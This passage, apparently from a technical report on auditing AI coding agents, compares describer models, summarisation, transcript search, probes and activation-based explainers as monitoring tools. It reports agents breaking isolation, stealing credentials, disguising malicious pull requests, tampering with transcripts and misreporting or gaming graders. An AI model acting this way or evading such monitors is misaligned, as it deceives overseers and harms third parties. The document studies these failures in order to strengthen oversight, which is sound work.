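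For the session edit, a describer model might produce any of these sentences:

| Description | What is wrong with it |
|---|---|
| Accepts login sessions for 30 days after they expire. | Nothing, if no other code rejects them first |
| Adds a 30-day grace period to session validation. | True, but "grace period" makes it sound routine |
| Improves session expiry handling. | Omits the effect and presents it as an improvement |
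| Fixes a timing issue in the session test. | Repeats the agent's account |
| Accepts sessions for 60 days after they expire. | Contradicts the diff |
| Tolerates clock drift between servers. | Invents a purpose that the diff doesn't support |

Resemblance scores and average ratings don't count false statements, so it is hard to say how often a current model would make each kind of error. Gong and colleagues did count errors, but in agents' descriptions of their own work. The mix of errors depended on the task. Among the flawed descriptions of bug fixes, 53.5% described changes that the agent hadn't made. For refactorings, the most common problem was leaving out significant changes, at 40.5%.

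A describer model that reads only the diff should make fewer errors of the kind found in the bug fixes, since it has no plan or intention to report as finished work. There is less reason to expect fewer omissions, because a model that summarises a large diff in one sentence has to drop most of it, whoever wrote the code. The 974 pull requests that Gong and colleagues labelled by hand are public, so researchers could test this by running a describer model on the same diffs.

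Describing one edit at a time should help. *Code Change Characteristics and Description Alignment* (2026) found agents better than humans at describing individual commits, and humans better at summarising whole pull requests. The study relied on similarity scores, so this is weak evidence. It measured how well a commit message fits its diff by having a separate model write a message from the diff alone and comparing the two. In an audit trail, an overseer could compare the agent's account with an independent description in the same way, and look first at the edits where they disagree. For the session edit, a disagreement between "Fix timing issue in session test" and "Accepts login sessions for 30 days after they expire" would be worth checking.

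### How independent is the second model?

Even if the describer model doesn't see the agent's messages, it reads the names and comments the agent wrote in the code. It could easily copy a purpose such as "allow for clock drift between servers" from a comment above `GRACE`. Any text in a change can influence the model that reads it.

A program can strip the comments and replace the names that the edit introduced:

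```
-    return now < session.expires_at
+    v1 = timedelta(days=30)
+    return now < session.expires_at + v1
```

The edit's effect is as easy to work out from `v1` as from `GRACE`, but `v1` doesn't suggest a few minutes' grace. Names that were already in the file, such as `expires_at`, stay as they are, though they may not be neutral, since an agent may have chosen them in an earlier session.

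Stripping the agent's comments and names can make code harder for a model to understand. A new 200-line module, for example, would be hard to follow with every name replaced. Some comments also affect how tools treat the code, such as one that makes a type checker skip a line, so the harness should report any comment it removes. In an instruction file, the text itself is the change, so there is nothing to strip. Another option is to have the model describe the edit twice, with and without the agent's comments and names. If the description is "accepts expired sessions" without them but "tolerates clock drift" with them, the agent's wording has probably influenced the second description. Describing the edit twice doubles the number of model calls.

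Even with neutral text, the describer model may make the same mistakes as the agent. For example, the agent may have changed `timeout` from 30 to 3000 in a configuration file, assuming the value was in milliseconds when the application reads it in seconds. A model trained on similar code could make the same assumption and write "Sets the timeout to 3 seconds", when the new timeout is actually 50 minutes. As with self-reports, the model's overall accuracy matters less than whether it correctly describes the edits that the agent got wrong.

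A describer model from the agent's own family may share its blind spots, which is a reason to use one from another family, though the evidence for this is thin. In the security exercise that Exame reported, a model missed violations by an older model from its own family, but the exercise did not compare it with a model from a different developer. Different families are also trained on much of the same public code, so changing the family probably reduces the overlap in blind spots without removing it.

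Current products tend to use two models from the same provider. Claude Code's labels come from Haiku, and Qwen's sample configuration uses a Qwen model. Privacy is one reason. If the fast model comes from a different provider, that company receives parts of the user's files and command output, possibly including passwords. Qwen advises users who are concerned about this to stay with one provider. An organisation could use another company's model without sharing this data by running an open-weight model, which anyone can download, on its own machines. It would then have to pay for the hardware and might have to accept a weaker model.

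### Requiring each claim to cite its lines

The most promising check on a describer model's output is probably to make it show where each claim comes from. If the removed line of the session diff is line 1 and the added lines are 2 and 3, the stored entry might be:

```
Accepts login sessions for 30 days after they expire.
    changed lines: 1, 2, 3
    other code used: require_login
```

An ordinary program can then run several checks without understanding the code:

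- The cited lines exist, and at least one of them changed.
- Every number in the sentence appears in a cited line. "60 days" would fail, because the diff contains only 30. A correct conversion such as "one month" would need a rule of its own.
- Every changed line supports at least one claim. If the edit had also deleted a line that records failed logins and the description didn't cite it, the entry would show "1 changed line not described".

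Checking for uncited lines can reveal omissions that a comparison of the agent's claims with the diff would miss. A vague description such as "Improves session expiry handling" could still cite all three lines and pass every check.

A citation to a real line also doesn't prove that the line supports the claim. The false warning about SQL injection would pass the citation check, because the function it names is in the changed code. A person can compare a claim with its cited lines much faster than with a whole diff, but not 2,000 times a day. A third model could do it instead, given only one claim and its cited lines. That model could also be wrong, and it wouldn't see code elsewhere that can make a harmless-looking line matter.

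This costs more than a short label. If the full diff and surrounding code come to ten times as much text as Qwen's truncated fields, and the checking call costs as much as the description, each edit would cost about $0.02 at Qwen's rate of $0.001 per label, and 2,000 edits a day would cost about $40. A larger model would cost more. Many of an agent's actions are simple reads, though, which don't need a model, so the money could go to the edits. Qwen's ideas for future work include a fixed label, "Read" followed by the file name, for a batch that reads a single file.

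## Do summaries stay accurate over thousands of actions?

Suppose a describer model gets every single edit right. A reader could still miss the 30-day change if the agent made it in three steps:

1. It adds a setting called `SESSION_GRACE_DAYS` with the value 0.
2. It changes the last line of `is_valid` to add that number of days to the expiry time.
3. Six hundred actions later, while tidying a configuration file, it changes the setting from 0 to 30.

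Accurate descriptions of the three edits might be "Adds an unused setting", "Makes the session check use a setting that is currently 0, so nothing changes" and "Changes SESSION_GRACE_DAYS from 0 to 30". Only the third edit has an effect, and the describer model can't work out what it is unless it also receives the code of `is_valid`.

The harness could catch this case by comparing the project's files at the start and end of the session and describing the overall change. But the diff for a whole session may be thousands of lines long, and many actions don't change any files. In *Monitoring computer use via hierarchical summarization*, Sumers, Agarwal and colleagues give the example of an agent that clicks a button on a website. The agent could be testing the site or be part of a click farm, which defrauds advertisers with fake clicks. The description "clicks the button" is accurate either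 way, and a reader can only detect the fraud by considering the clicks together.

A person who read all 2,000 lines of a day's log might notice such patterns, but the reading would take nearly three hours, and the important lines could be hundreds of entries apart. So a language model has to do much of the reading, either by condensing the log or by searching it.

### Summarising the summaries

In hierarchical summarising, a model condenses small parts of a record, then condenses the results, and repeats this until the text is short enough to read. Sumers and colleagues built a two-level version at Anthropic for computer use, a feature that lets the company's Claude models operate a computer. They published it in February 2025. It works like this:

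1. A model reads one interaction, which can be hundreds of thousands of tokens long (a token is a short piece of text, often part of a word). It writes a summary of a few hundred tokens that covers what the user intended and what happened in the real world.
2. A model reads hundreds of these summaries at once, usually all from the same user. It reports the kinds of use it found and any potential harms, and cites representative interactions.
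3. The model also assigns the report to a harm tier, which determines whether a person reviews it.
4. The reviewer reads the report. If it seems to show a violation, the reviewer opens the cited interactions and a random sample of others.

The prompt lists known harms and includes an instruction to flag clear harms that aren't on the list. The system flagged attempts to buy ingredients for explosives, which the list didn't include.

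Anthropic staff compared the first-level summaries with the original interactions. They rated 96% of them as accurate enough for judging harm and 98% as complete enough, though a summary with minor flaws could pass. At those rates, a report based on 300 summaries would draw on about 12 that were too inaccurate and 6 that left out too much. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a 2024 model, wrote the summaries, so a current model might do better.

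There is less evidence about the second level, which Sumers and colleagues call harder to measure. They found its reports "highly reliable indicators of usage patterns" but gave no figure. Their reviewers opened the original interactions only after a report had suggested a problem, so this check was much better at finding false alarms than missed harms. The system was also designed to catch customers misusing Claude, not to check on Claude itself.

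### How much each level loses

Suppose that each level condenses about seven lines into one. Four levels would then reduce a day's 2,000 lines to a single line. If each level keeps a rare but important event with probability 0.9, independently of the others, the event reaches the top with probability:

```
0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.656
```

So it survives about 66% of the time, and the reader of the top line misses about a third of such events.

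| Chance of keeping the event at each level | After two levels | After four levels |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 81% | 66% |
| 95% | 90% | 81% |
| 99% | 98% | 96% |

For the event to survive four levels 95% of the time, each level would have to keep it 98.7% of the time.

The levels probably aren't independent, though. If an agent deletes a customer database, the summary at every level is likely to include it, so the true figure for that event could be close to 100%. For an event that sounds routine, the figure could be much lower than 66%. Once one level shortens "Accepts login sessions for 30 days after they expire" to "Improves session handling", the levels above it lack the details that would show the change is important.

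Using fewer levels doesn't necessarily help. Two levels could also reduce 2,000 lines to one, but each summary would have to cover about 45 lines and would presumably leave out more.

A summariser also tends to describe what is typical. "Fixed the session tests and tidied the configuration" might summarise 1,999 out of 2,000 actions well but omit the other one. An ordinary program could copy some facts directly into the top-level summary, such as any tested change in who can log in, but someone has to choose those facts in advance. Citations like those in Anthropic's system let a reader check what a summary includes, but they are little help in finding what it omits.

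### Searching by question

The alternative is to keep the full record and ask a question about every transcript, such as "Did the agent change who can log in?" A model reads the original text and returns the passages that seem to match. This avoids losing details over four rounds of summarizing, but the overseer has to think of the question. Each new question may also mean paying for a model to read the whole record again.

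Transluce, an AI research lab, built Docent, a tool that summarises, groups and searches agents' transcripts. Users can ask it why an agent keeps failing a test. According to Transluce, it can also help turn a vague idea such as "cheating" into a detailed procedure for a model to apply to each transcript.

Transluce explains that Docent's analysis plans separate query steps, which filter or count records by fixed rules, from reading steps, which use a language model to evaluate what the queries returned. An auditor can therefore rerun the queries and get the same answer, and concentrate any checking by hand on the reading steps.

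In a demonstration on the mathematics site 3Blue1Brown, Transluce used Docent to find out why OpenAI's GPT-5.1 Codex scored 6.5 percentage points below GPT-5 Codex on Terminal-Bench, a test of command-line work. It traced the drop to timeouts, which occurred in 49% of the newer model's runs and 29% of the older one's. A program can confirm those counts, so this kind of finding is among the easiest to trust. The demonstration doesn't show how often Docent would miss a rare action.

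Organisations that test AI models have begun to write down how to do such searches properly. *Seven simple steps for log analysis in AI systems* (Dubois, Zorer and colleagues, 2026) proposes a common procedure based on the practice of several of them, including the UK AI Security Institute and METR. NIST, whose AI centre contributed to the work, describes designing and validating each search tool repeatedly, because the first wording of a question may not work.

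A record can also be organised by piece of code instead of by time. *TraceCoder* (Alssadi, Syed and colleagues, 2026) links every revised piece of a program to the failed test that prompted the revision, along with the test's output and the model's explanation. A reader who asked about the `GRACE` line would find the failing session test. The test output comes directly from the tool, but the explanation is still the agent's account.

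### METR's investigation of the Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, OpenAI gave tens of thousands of agents a set of hacking exercises, many of which were impossible to solve as intended. The agents were supposed to be isolated from each other, but about 1,200 found a way to exchange messages, and about 700 went on to attack Hugging Face, mainly to learn how the exercises were scored. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, describe how they reconstructed what happened. Wijk and Cotra work for METR, and Greenblatt, who works for Redwood Research, was on contract to METR.

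They spent six days at OpenAI over three visits. Their evidence was over 70,000 messages and files and about 1,300 transcripts, many of them millions of tokens long. Even if the transcripts averaged only one million tokens, one person reading 250 words a minute would need more than 30 years of full-time work to read them.

Agents running on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol therefore did most of the reading, often by managing further agents of their own. The main procedure combined searching with summarising:

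1. The researchers chose 12 kinds of behaviour to search for, such as attacking Hugging Face or considering whether to alert a human.
2. For each one, GPT-5.6 Sol read every transcript in sections. It listed the most relevant entries, explained each one and rated its importance from 1 to 5.
3. An analysis agent read the highest-rated entries and a random sample of the others, went back to some of the transcripts, and wrote up its conclusions.
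4. The researchers read these write-ups and checked what they could against the original text.

The investigation used roughly $400,000 in credits that OpenAI provided free for its models. That is about $300 per transcript, although the credits also paid for analysing the messages and for work that the researchers later redid.

Even after all this condensing, the agents' analysis still ran to well over a thousand pages. It was often hard to follow and often didn't highlight the most important findings. For three of the 12 searches, the researchers didn't have time to read and use much of the final analysis.

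### Errors in the analysis

Wijk and colleagues describe the mistakes they caught. One analysis agent left out a large amount of data when it made a draft figure, and nobody noticed for some time. Another invented several differences between two sets of transcripts. When the researchers asked an agent to look for anything interesting, many of its claims were wrong, although it found some real conflicts between agents. The search for agents that had considered alerting a human returned ten cases, of which only three to six were real.

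The most relevant problem for an audit trail is that GPT-5.6 Sol often uncritically adopted the viewpoint of the agent it was reviewing. In one case, an agent used stolen credentials to open a malicious draft pull request in a private Hugging Face project. It wrote the commit message "isolated diagnostics" and titled the request "Draft: CI diagnostics" (CI is the automatic testing of code changes). GPT-5.6 Sol's write-up didn't make clear that this was malicious and deceptive, and Wijk and colleagues call the analysis "substantially misleading".

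They then asked another analysis agent to review the case. It suggested that the original write-up might have *overstated* the problem, because the agent under review had approval from the other agents on the message board and might have believed it had the project owner's too. The researchers found no evidence that either analysis agent had understated the deception on purpose.

Partial cooperation carries this danger because the analysis agents read both the acting agent's reasoning and its actions. A describer model that saw only the changed code might have done better here, but it would have lacked the context that showed the credentials were stolen. Wijk and colleagues didn't test this.

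The investigation's results also depended on what the researchers searched for and which criteria they used. A general search for deception missed the falsified tool calls mentioned earlier, which the researchers discovered in follow-up work. They then added a search specifically for tampering, which led them to the 96 transcripts but still missed some cases they knew about. At least 20% of the agents showed a clear interest in tampering with their transcripts, but earlier estimates, which used looser criteria and also counted some other forms of cheating, were around 50%.

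Another reason for caution is that GPT-5.6 Sol was also the model behind about 5% of the agents in the incident, and those agents had cooperated in activity they knew was unwanted. The researchers noticed no case of the model lying in its analysis, but they aren't confident they would have detected one.

### Where the analysis held up

The analysis agents did better when someone could check the answer. To find out how complete their data was, the researchers picked 100 messages at random and had an agent search the transcripts for the action that produced each one. It found the exact action for 93 messages, and a person could confirm each match by opening the transcript. For another six, it probably identified which agent had written the message.

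A failed search was much less informative. On an earlier visit, with about 285 transcripts, the researchers had traced only 3 of 15 messages about the attack. OpenAI later searched the same transcripts more thoroughly and traced 6, so the earlier search had missed at least half of the messages that could be traced.

The agents also helped reconstruct when each action happened, since the transcripts didn't include times for individual actions. The researchers hid about 139,000 known times one by one and estimated each from its neighbours. The median error was about 12 seconds, and 99.8% of the estimates were within five minutes, but the worst was about nine hours out. This test favoured parts of the transcripts with many known times.

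Wijk and colleagues think that a reasonable human researcher with enough time would have avoided most of the errors and written more useful reports. They also say that a similar investigation would have been "completely infeasible" without AI help in the time they had. Both claims seem right, so an overseer with a record this long has to choose in practice between an unreliable reading of all of it and a careful reading of a tiny part. The investigation can't provide an error rate, because nobody has a complete and correct account of the incident to compare its findings with.

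### Planting errors to measure the reader

Researchers can get an error rate by planting mistakes in a report and counting how many a model finds. *DiscoveryAgent* (Queen, Ciucă and colleagues, 2026) did this with a system that carries out scientific research. DiscoveryAgent saves a checkpoint of every query, with its report and a copy of any code. "Audit agents" that take no part in producing the research can then use these checkpoints to answer a scientist's questions and rerun analyses.

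The researchers took 50 claims from a DiscoveryAgent report, altered 25 of them to make the results look better, and asked an auditor to find the false ones. They repeated this with five different selections of claims. They scored the auditor by F1, which combines precision (the share of flagged claims that were false) with recall (the share of false claims that it flagged):

```
F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)
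```

As the auditor, GPT-5.6 Sol achieved an F1 of 0.965 with the research record and 0.268 with only the report. Flagging all 50 claims would have scored 0.667, so the auditor could evidently do very little with the report alone. This is good evidence for giving a reviewing model the record as well as the agent's summary.

The auditor's precision would be lower in an ordinary log, where false claims are rarer. If precision and recall were both 0.965, the auditor wrongly flagged about 3.5% of the true claims. In a log of 2,000 claims with 10 false ones, the same rates would produce about 70 false alarms alongside the 10 real errors. A person could still check those 80 claims much faster than all 2,000.

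Queen and colleagues also ran auditors on the less neatly organised records of two other systems, and the scores were lower. In one report, a figure for data coverage had been raised from 44.3% to 58.7%. Only three of six auditors noticed, because the summary they found only pointed to another file that held the true value. In another case, the researchers had removed a warning that the same data had been used both to choose a model and to evaluate it. All three auditors missed this, though the evidence was in the record, scattered across separate experiments. This is only one example of an omission, however.

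A second experiment tested whether audit agents help people. Eight reviewers had an hour to find planted errors in a research paper. Four had the paper and its code, while the other four also had the checkpoints and an audit agent. The group with audit agents reported 33 problems, 14 of which matched a planted error, compared with 1 of 21 in the other group. The size of the difference is very uncertain because each group had only four people. The audit agent may not explain the whole difference either, since some of the planted errors misrepresented the agent's logs and only one group had the full record.

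An audit agent also found a problem that nobody had planted. It traced some of DiscoveryAgent's predictions to test data that the system had downloaded despite instructions not to, and identified the research round in which this happened. The researchers went back to the checkpoint before that round, tightened the restrictions and ran the later rounds again.

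## Can the description be read from the model's activations?

An agent's model computes thousands of numbers, called activations, for every token it reads or writes, whether or not it explains what it is doing. If researchers could interpret these activations, they might learn what the agent was about to do without relying on its account. So far, they can use activations to predict some simple facts about an agent's next action quite accurately. They can also turn activations into sentences, but these are often vague or wrong.

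A language model passes each token through a stack of layers. Each layer represents the token as a long list of numbers, called a vector, which the next layer updates. The vector depends on all the text so far, so the vector at the end of a prompt can contain information about the whole conversation and what the model will write next. People can rarely interpret the individual numbers.

### How a linear probe works

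A probe is a small classifier trained to read one property from these vectors. A linear probe multiplies each number by a weight and adds up the results. For a vector of 4,096 numbers:

```
score = w1 × a1 + w2 × a2 + ... + w4096 × a4096 + b
probability = 1 / (1 + e^(-score))
```

To train a probe, researchers run the model on many examples and record the activation vector at the same layer and point in each. They label every example, for instance with 1 if the agent's next command changed a file and 0 if it didn't. A standard method called logistic regression then finds the weights that best separate the two groups. Training the probe doesn't change the model, and using the probe takes almost no computing time.

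A high score on new examples shows that the probe can predict the label from the activations, but the probe could be using anything that tends to accompany the label.

### Predicting that a command will overwrite a file

Sarfati tested whether a probe could detect from a model's activations that its next command would change an existing file, a question that matters for an audit trail. The paper, *Reading an impending file overwrite inside GLM-5.3-Flash before the command is written*, comes from Goodfire, a company that studies the internal workings of AI models.

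The agent worked on real bug reports from 12 public software projects. In 200 sessions it was told to fix the bug. In another 100 it was told only to write a diagnosis in a new file, without changing any existing files. Its only tool was a bash shell, which it could call up to 40 times per session. It ran 7,914 commands in total. After each one, the harness compared the hashes of the project's files with a snapshot from the start of the session. It labelled 546 commands as overwrites, meaning that they changed or removed a file that existed at the start.

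About 91% of the overwrites were Python scripts, but only 12.8% of the Python commands were overwrites. A probe that only recognised Python would therefore score well if most of the other commands were searches and file listings. To prevent this, Sarfati paired all but two of the overwrites with a harmless command that used the same mechanism, such as another Python script. The commands in each pair came from different sessions, but from similar points in those sessions and with prompts of similar length.

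The probe used layer 35 activations at the marker that opens a tool call. At that point the model has started the call but hasn't written any of the command. Sarfati trained the probe on eight projects and tested it once on the other four.

Sarfati measured the probe's accuracy by AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen overwrite gets a higher score than a randomly chosen harmless command, so guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ordering gives 1. On the 350 matched test commands, 175 overwrites and 175 harmless commands, the probe's AUROC was 0.986. This is equivalent to ordering all but about 430 of the 30,625 possible pairs of one overwrite and one harmless command correctly.

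Simpler explanations didn't account for this. A classifier given only the step of the session, the prompt's length and whether the model had written any reasoning scored 0.576. A probe trained to recognise Python commands scored 0.655 when Sarfati used it to predict overwrites.

Sarfati also compared the probe with methods that read the agent's reasoning. For the 156 test commands that had any reasoning before them, the results were:

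| Method | AUROC |
|---|---|
| Probe on the activations | 0.994 |
| Language model (Claude Sonnet 5) reading the reasoning | 0.893 |
| Classifier using word counts in the reasoning | 0.893 |
| List of keywords, weighted using the training projects | 0.786 |
| Fixed list of keywords | 0.635 |

When both were set to give false alarms on 1.1% of the harmless commands, the probe caught 96.9% of these overwrites and the language model caught 9.4%. In its reasoning, the agent tended to discuss what the code should do rather than whether the next command would write to a file. The agent had written no reasoning for the other 194 test commands, and the probe still scored 0.978 on them.

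However, none of these methods read the command itself. A harness can inspect a finished command before running it, so a log gains little from predicting the command a moment earlier. A simple classifier that read the commands scored 0.966 on all 350 after training on only 738 examples, and a capable language model would probably do better.

### The first probe's mistake

Sarfati's first attempt had scored equally well, but for a bad reason. In that set of 300 sessions, the agent had a file-editing tool as well as the shell, and it used the editing tool for 561 of its 579 overwrites. The probe scored 0.981 on test calls, but a classifier given only the name of the upcoming tool scored 0.959. The probe could therefore have done nearly as well by predicting the tool's name, which any harness already logs.

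This is why Sarfati removed the editing tool and matched the commands by mechanism. The first probe had also learned something about overwriting, since it scored 0.940 on the new matched test without retraining. The original test could not have shown this, so interpreting any probe result requires knowing what the harmless examples were.

### What the model intended and what happened

To use a probe in practice, someone has to choose a score above which it raises a flag. Sarfati set the threshold so that the probe would catch 90% of the overwrites in the training projects. In the test projects, it caught 93.8% of the overwrites and flagged 2.9% of the matched harmless commands:

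| | Existing file changed | No existing file changed |
|---|---|---|
| Probe raised a flag | 166 | 5, mostly edits that the agent attempted but that failed |
| Probe raised no flag | 11, mostly indirect changes | 170 |

One kind of false alarm was a search-and-replace command whose search text didn't match anything. The missed overwrites included ones made by a script the agent had written several steps earlier and by a test run containing `git stash`, which sets aside uncommitted changes to files. Sarfati concludes that the probe follows the model's intent to edit a file, while the label records the outcome.

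In one session, the agent moved to the wrong folder before running a script to patch a bug, so the script crashed and changed nothing. It then ran the same script from the right folder and changed three files. The agent was trying to do the same thing both times, but only the second command counts as an overwrite.

A file snapshot shows exactly which files changed, so a probe is most useful for what a snapshot can't show. If the probe flags a command that changed nothing, the agent may have tried to change a file and failed. If a file changes without a flag, the change may be a side effect the agent hadn't planned. The probe would be a poor substitute for the snapshot, partly because it tends to miss indirect edits like the `python tidy.py` command in the earlier example.

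"Intent" has a narrow meaning here. The probe should flag both the edit with `GRACE` and the edit with `expiry`, because both are deliberate changes to an existing file, but it can't show whether the agent meant to leave expired sessions open for 30 days.

A deployer would also have to decide which edits matter. The probe flagged 24 of 40 edits to files the agent had created earlier in the session, though Sarfati's rule counts such edits as harmless. It also flagged 2.5% of a small sample of ordinary harmless commands. In the sessions that asked for a fix, about 9% of commands were overwrites. At those rates, 2,000 commands would include about 188 overwrites. The probe would catch 176 of them, miss 12 and raise about 45 false alarms.

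The biggest gap in the evidence is that the model never broke the instruction to leave existing files alone, across 2,110 commands in the shell-only sessions and 2,864 calls in the earlier set. Every overwrite the probe caught was therefore allowed. An agent that knew it was breaking a rule might have different activations.

A probe also detects only the one property it was trained on. Finding out whether an edit makes it easier to log in would take a new probe and a new set of labelled edits, and file hashes can't provide those labels. The probe's output is a number, so someone still has to write the description.

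### Asking questions about activations

An activation oracle is a language model trained to answer questions about another model's activations. Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, built theirs from a copy of the model under study. To use one:

1. Run the original model on some text and record its vectors.
2. Write a prompt for the oracle that contains a question, such as "Is this a positive sentiment?", and one placeholder for each recorded vector.
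3. While the oracle processes each placeholder, add the recorded vector `v` to the oracle's own vector `h` at that position, after scaling it to the same length:

```
new h = h + |h| × v / |v|
```

4. Let the oracle write its answer.

Karvonen and colleagues trained their oracles on about a million examples with known answers. The oracles had to answer questions about the instructions a model had received, answer yes-or-no questions about a text, or predict the tokens just before or after those whose activations were recorded. For a model with 8 billion parameters, training took 10 hours on one H100, a high-end AI chip.

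One of their tests used models that other researchers had trained to give hints about a secret word without writing it. The oracle recovered the word 21% of the time, compared with 4% for the best earlier method of interpreting activations. On three of four tests, the oracles matched or beat the best alternative of any kind. These are advances, but an oracle that is wrong about four times out of five isn't ready to write log entries. Karvonen and colleagues also note that the oracle often answers even when its confidence is low, because they didn't train it to express uncertainty.

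*Current Activation Oracles Are Hard to Use on Safety-Relevant Tasks* reports that, in later tests on safety questions, the oracles often gave answers too vague to be proved wrong, and gave confident but made-up details when pushed to be specific. *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles* (2026) reports that about half of the free-text answers in tests of these released oracles were too generic to check. An audit trail full of entries like "The model is working on code" would be no better than mechanical labels.

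Bauer, De Schamphelaere and colleagues (2026) tried to fix these problems in *Building Better Activation Oracles*. They also released AObench, a set of tests for oracles that includes separate scores for vagueness and invented details. Their main change was to the training questions. A language model split another model's chain of thought in two and wrote a question about the second part. The question had to be hard to answer from the words of the first part but plausibly answerable from its activations.

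This and other changes, such as using several layers at once, raised the overall AObench score from 0.244 to 0.435, on a scale where guessing scores 0. The oracles became less vague and invented fewer details. Even so, Bauer and colleagues call the gains in capability marginal and warn that oracles still hallucinate frequently. Oracles trained further on narrow tasks never did better than simple linear probes, so an overseer who knows the question in advance may as well use a probe.

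Asking the oracle the same question several times helps to identify unreliable answers. On the secret-word test, one version of the oracle was right 46.6% of the time. Bauer and colleagues then asked it each question 10 times and kept an answer only if at least 8 of the 10 agreed. Of the answers they kept, 94.3% were right, but these covered only 19.4% of the questions. At the same rates, an overseer who did this for 2,000 actions would have descriptions of fewer than 400.

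How the overseer phrases the question also matters. Some oracles usually answer "No" to yes-or-no questions, whatever the activations contain. On one task this bias led to 50% accuracy, although the relative strength of "Yes" and "No" still separated the cases well (AUROC 0.83). *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) deals with a similar bias by asking whether a model believes it is in evaluation or deployment, presenting the two options in both orders, and averaging the results.

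### Oracles that inherit a blind spot

An oracle normally starts as a copy of the model it will examine. If that model has a bad habit, the oracle may be unable to report it.

In *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* (2026), researchers trained oracles on models that were hiding a secret word. The oracles failed to recover the word, although it was still in the activations. An oracle's failure to find information therefore doesn't prove that the information is missing.

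In August 2026, Fornasiere, Menon and colleagues, in *Activation Oracles significantly underperform without a safe base model*, found the same problem with habits instead of words. They used small language models with one of two fixations, Italian food or military submarines. They then built an oracle from a model with each fixation and a third from a neutral model. Each oracle examined models of both kinds as they responded to unrelated prompts, and another language model tried to identify the fixation from the oracle's answers. A summary of the work, MINT Research's *Activation oracles miss the quirk built into their own base model*, gives these approximate detection rates from its charts:

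| Oracle built from | Italian-food models | Submarine models |
|---|---|---|
| Neutral model | 65% | 69% |
| Italian-food model | 19% | 70% |
| Submarine model | 57% | 3% |

Each oracle could detect the other fixation but mostly missed its own. In this test, the oracles received the difference between the examined model's activations and those of the model the oracles were built from. When they received the raw activations instead, all the detection rates fell, but each oracle was still worst at finding its own fixation.

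Fornasiere and colleagues suggest an explanation. If a fixation affects the activations in every training example but no correct answer mentions it, the oracle learns to ignore it and continues to do so in other models. They present this as an intuition, not a proven mechanism.

Earlier experiments avoided the problem because researchers built the oracle from a clean model and then gave a copy of that model the bad habit. A company checking its own agent may not have a clean version. If the agent learned during its main training to make tests pass by any means, an oracle built from the same model might fail to flag that tendency as unusual. The experiments used models with about a billion parameters and strong, artificial fixations, so the effect could be weaker in practice.

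### Describing activations without asking a question

A natural-language autoencoder writes a description of an activation without a question to prompt it. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, developed the method at Anthropic. It uses two modified copies of the model under study:

1. The verbalizer receives one vector and writes a few short passages about it.
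2. The reconstructor receives only those passages and tries to produce the original vector.
3. Training rewards the verbalizer when the reconstructed vector is close to the original, and adjusts the reconstructor to bring it closer.

No person has to label what the activations mean. The researchers measure success by the fraction of variance explained:

```
FVE = 1 - (reconstruction error / error from always guessing the average vector)
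```

A value of 1 means perfect reconstruction. The trained systems reached 0.6 to 0.8, so the descriptions contain much but not all of the information in the vector.

The reward doesn't require the text to be true, or even readable. The researchers first trained the verbalizer on summaries that Claude Opus 4.5 had written of the text leading up to each vector, so that its descriptions would start out readable. They also checked whether the two copies had developed a hidden code. Paraphrasing the descriptions or translating them into French made the reconstructions only slightly worse, which suggests that the reconstructions relied mostly on the ordinary meaning of the words.

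One of their cases resembles the audit-trail problem. The researchers had Claude Opus 4.6 solve an arithmetic problem with a tool they had rigged to return 492 instead of the correct answer, 491. The model reported 491 and didn't mention the conflict. The descriptions suggested that it had worked out 491 before calling the tool and then relied on its own answer. The descriptions referred to deception only at the point where the model gave its answer, so the researchers think it noticed the discrepancy but hadn't planned to deceive. A separate method of tracing the model's computation supported the account of where 491 came from.

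In another case, Claude Mythos Preview used a macro in a task that forbade macros and set a variable called `No_macro_used` to true. The descriptions suggested that the model saw the variable as a way to mislead a grader, but this did not appear in its written output. A log with this kind of information would be valuable if readers could trust it.

The descriptions can also suggest that a model suspects it is being tested. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) reports signs of this on 26% of the problems in SWE-bench Verified, a coding benchmark, but in less than 1% of ordinary conversations on claude.ai. Sarfati's sessions used the same benchmark, though with a different model, so the agent might have always obeyed the no-edit instruction partly because it recognised a test.

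In a further test, an auditing agent had to find the hidden motive that researchers had trained into a model. Without access to the training data, it succeeded 12% to 15% of the time with these descriptions and less than 3% of the time with other tools.

### Where the descriptions go wrong

The descriptions often contain false claims. One quoted "Wearing my white jacket", which wasn't in the text. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that claims about the general theme were right more often than claims about specific details, and that claims repeated across neighbouring tokens were more likely to be true. They recommend reading the descriptions for themes and confirming anything important by another method.

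That is a serious limitation for an audit trail, because readers usually need specific details. A theme such as "the model is changing how sessions expire" is less useful to them than a detail such as "sessions stay valid for 30 days after they expire", and the diff is a far better source for that detail.

Nobody can check a claim about what the model was thinking as directly as they can check a claim about a text against the text. The best evidence comes from changing the activations and seeing whether the model's behavior changes. When Opus 4.6 was writing a rhyming couplet, a description of its activations suggested that it planned to end with "rabbit". The researchers edited the description to say "mouse", converted both versions back into vectors and added the difference to the model's activations. The model changed its rhyme about half the time. This is good evidence that the description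 had captured something the model was using, though it covers only one plan in one poem.

More training may not solve the problem. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that the rate of false claims stayed about the same as training continued. *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations* (Chen, 2026) found that unsupported details increased with more training, even as the descriptions became more useful for predicting behavior. Chen tested different models, which may explain the disagreement, and also proposes a modified training method that curbs the increase.

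In *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, Bazzani and Mossing (2026) tested some of the abilities an overseer would want, such as catching a model that silently makes something up. They improved the results by using several layers and positions at once, and also reduced the number of false claims. But with longer training, some of the auditing results improved at first and then got worse. Choosing the system with the best reconstruction score might therefore mean choosing a worse auditor.

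*Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) raises the more basic objection that a text may contain enough information to identify an activation without explaining why the model acted as it did. Similarly, a street address identifies a house without explaining why anyone built it there.

### Reading the activations or guessing from the text

Activations contain a lot of information about the text the model has just processed. An oracle could therefore recover the nearby words and answer the question from them, as any language model could if it were given those words. Researchers call this text inversion. For example, if an oracle answered "The agent is fixing a timing issue", it might have recovered that phrase from the agent's last message.

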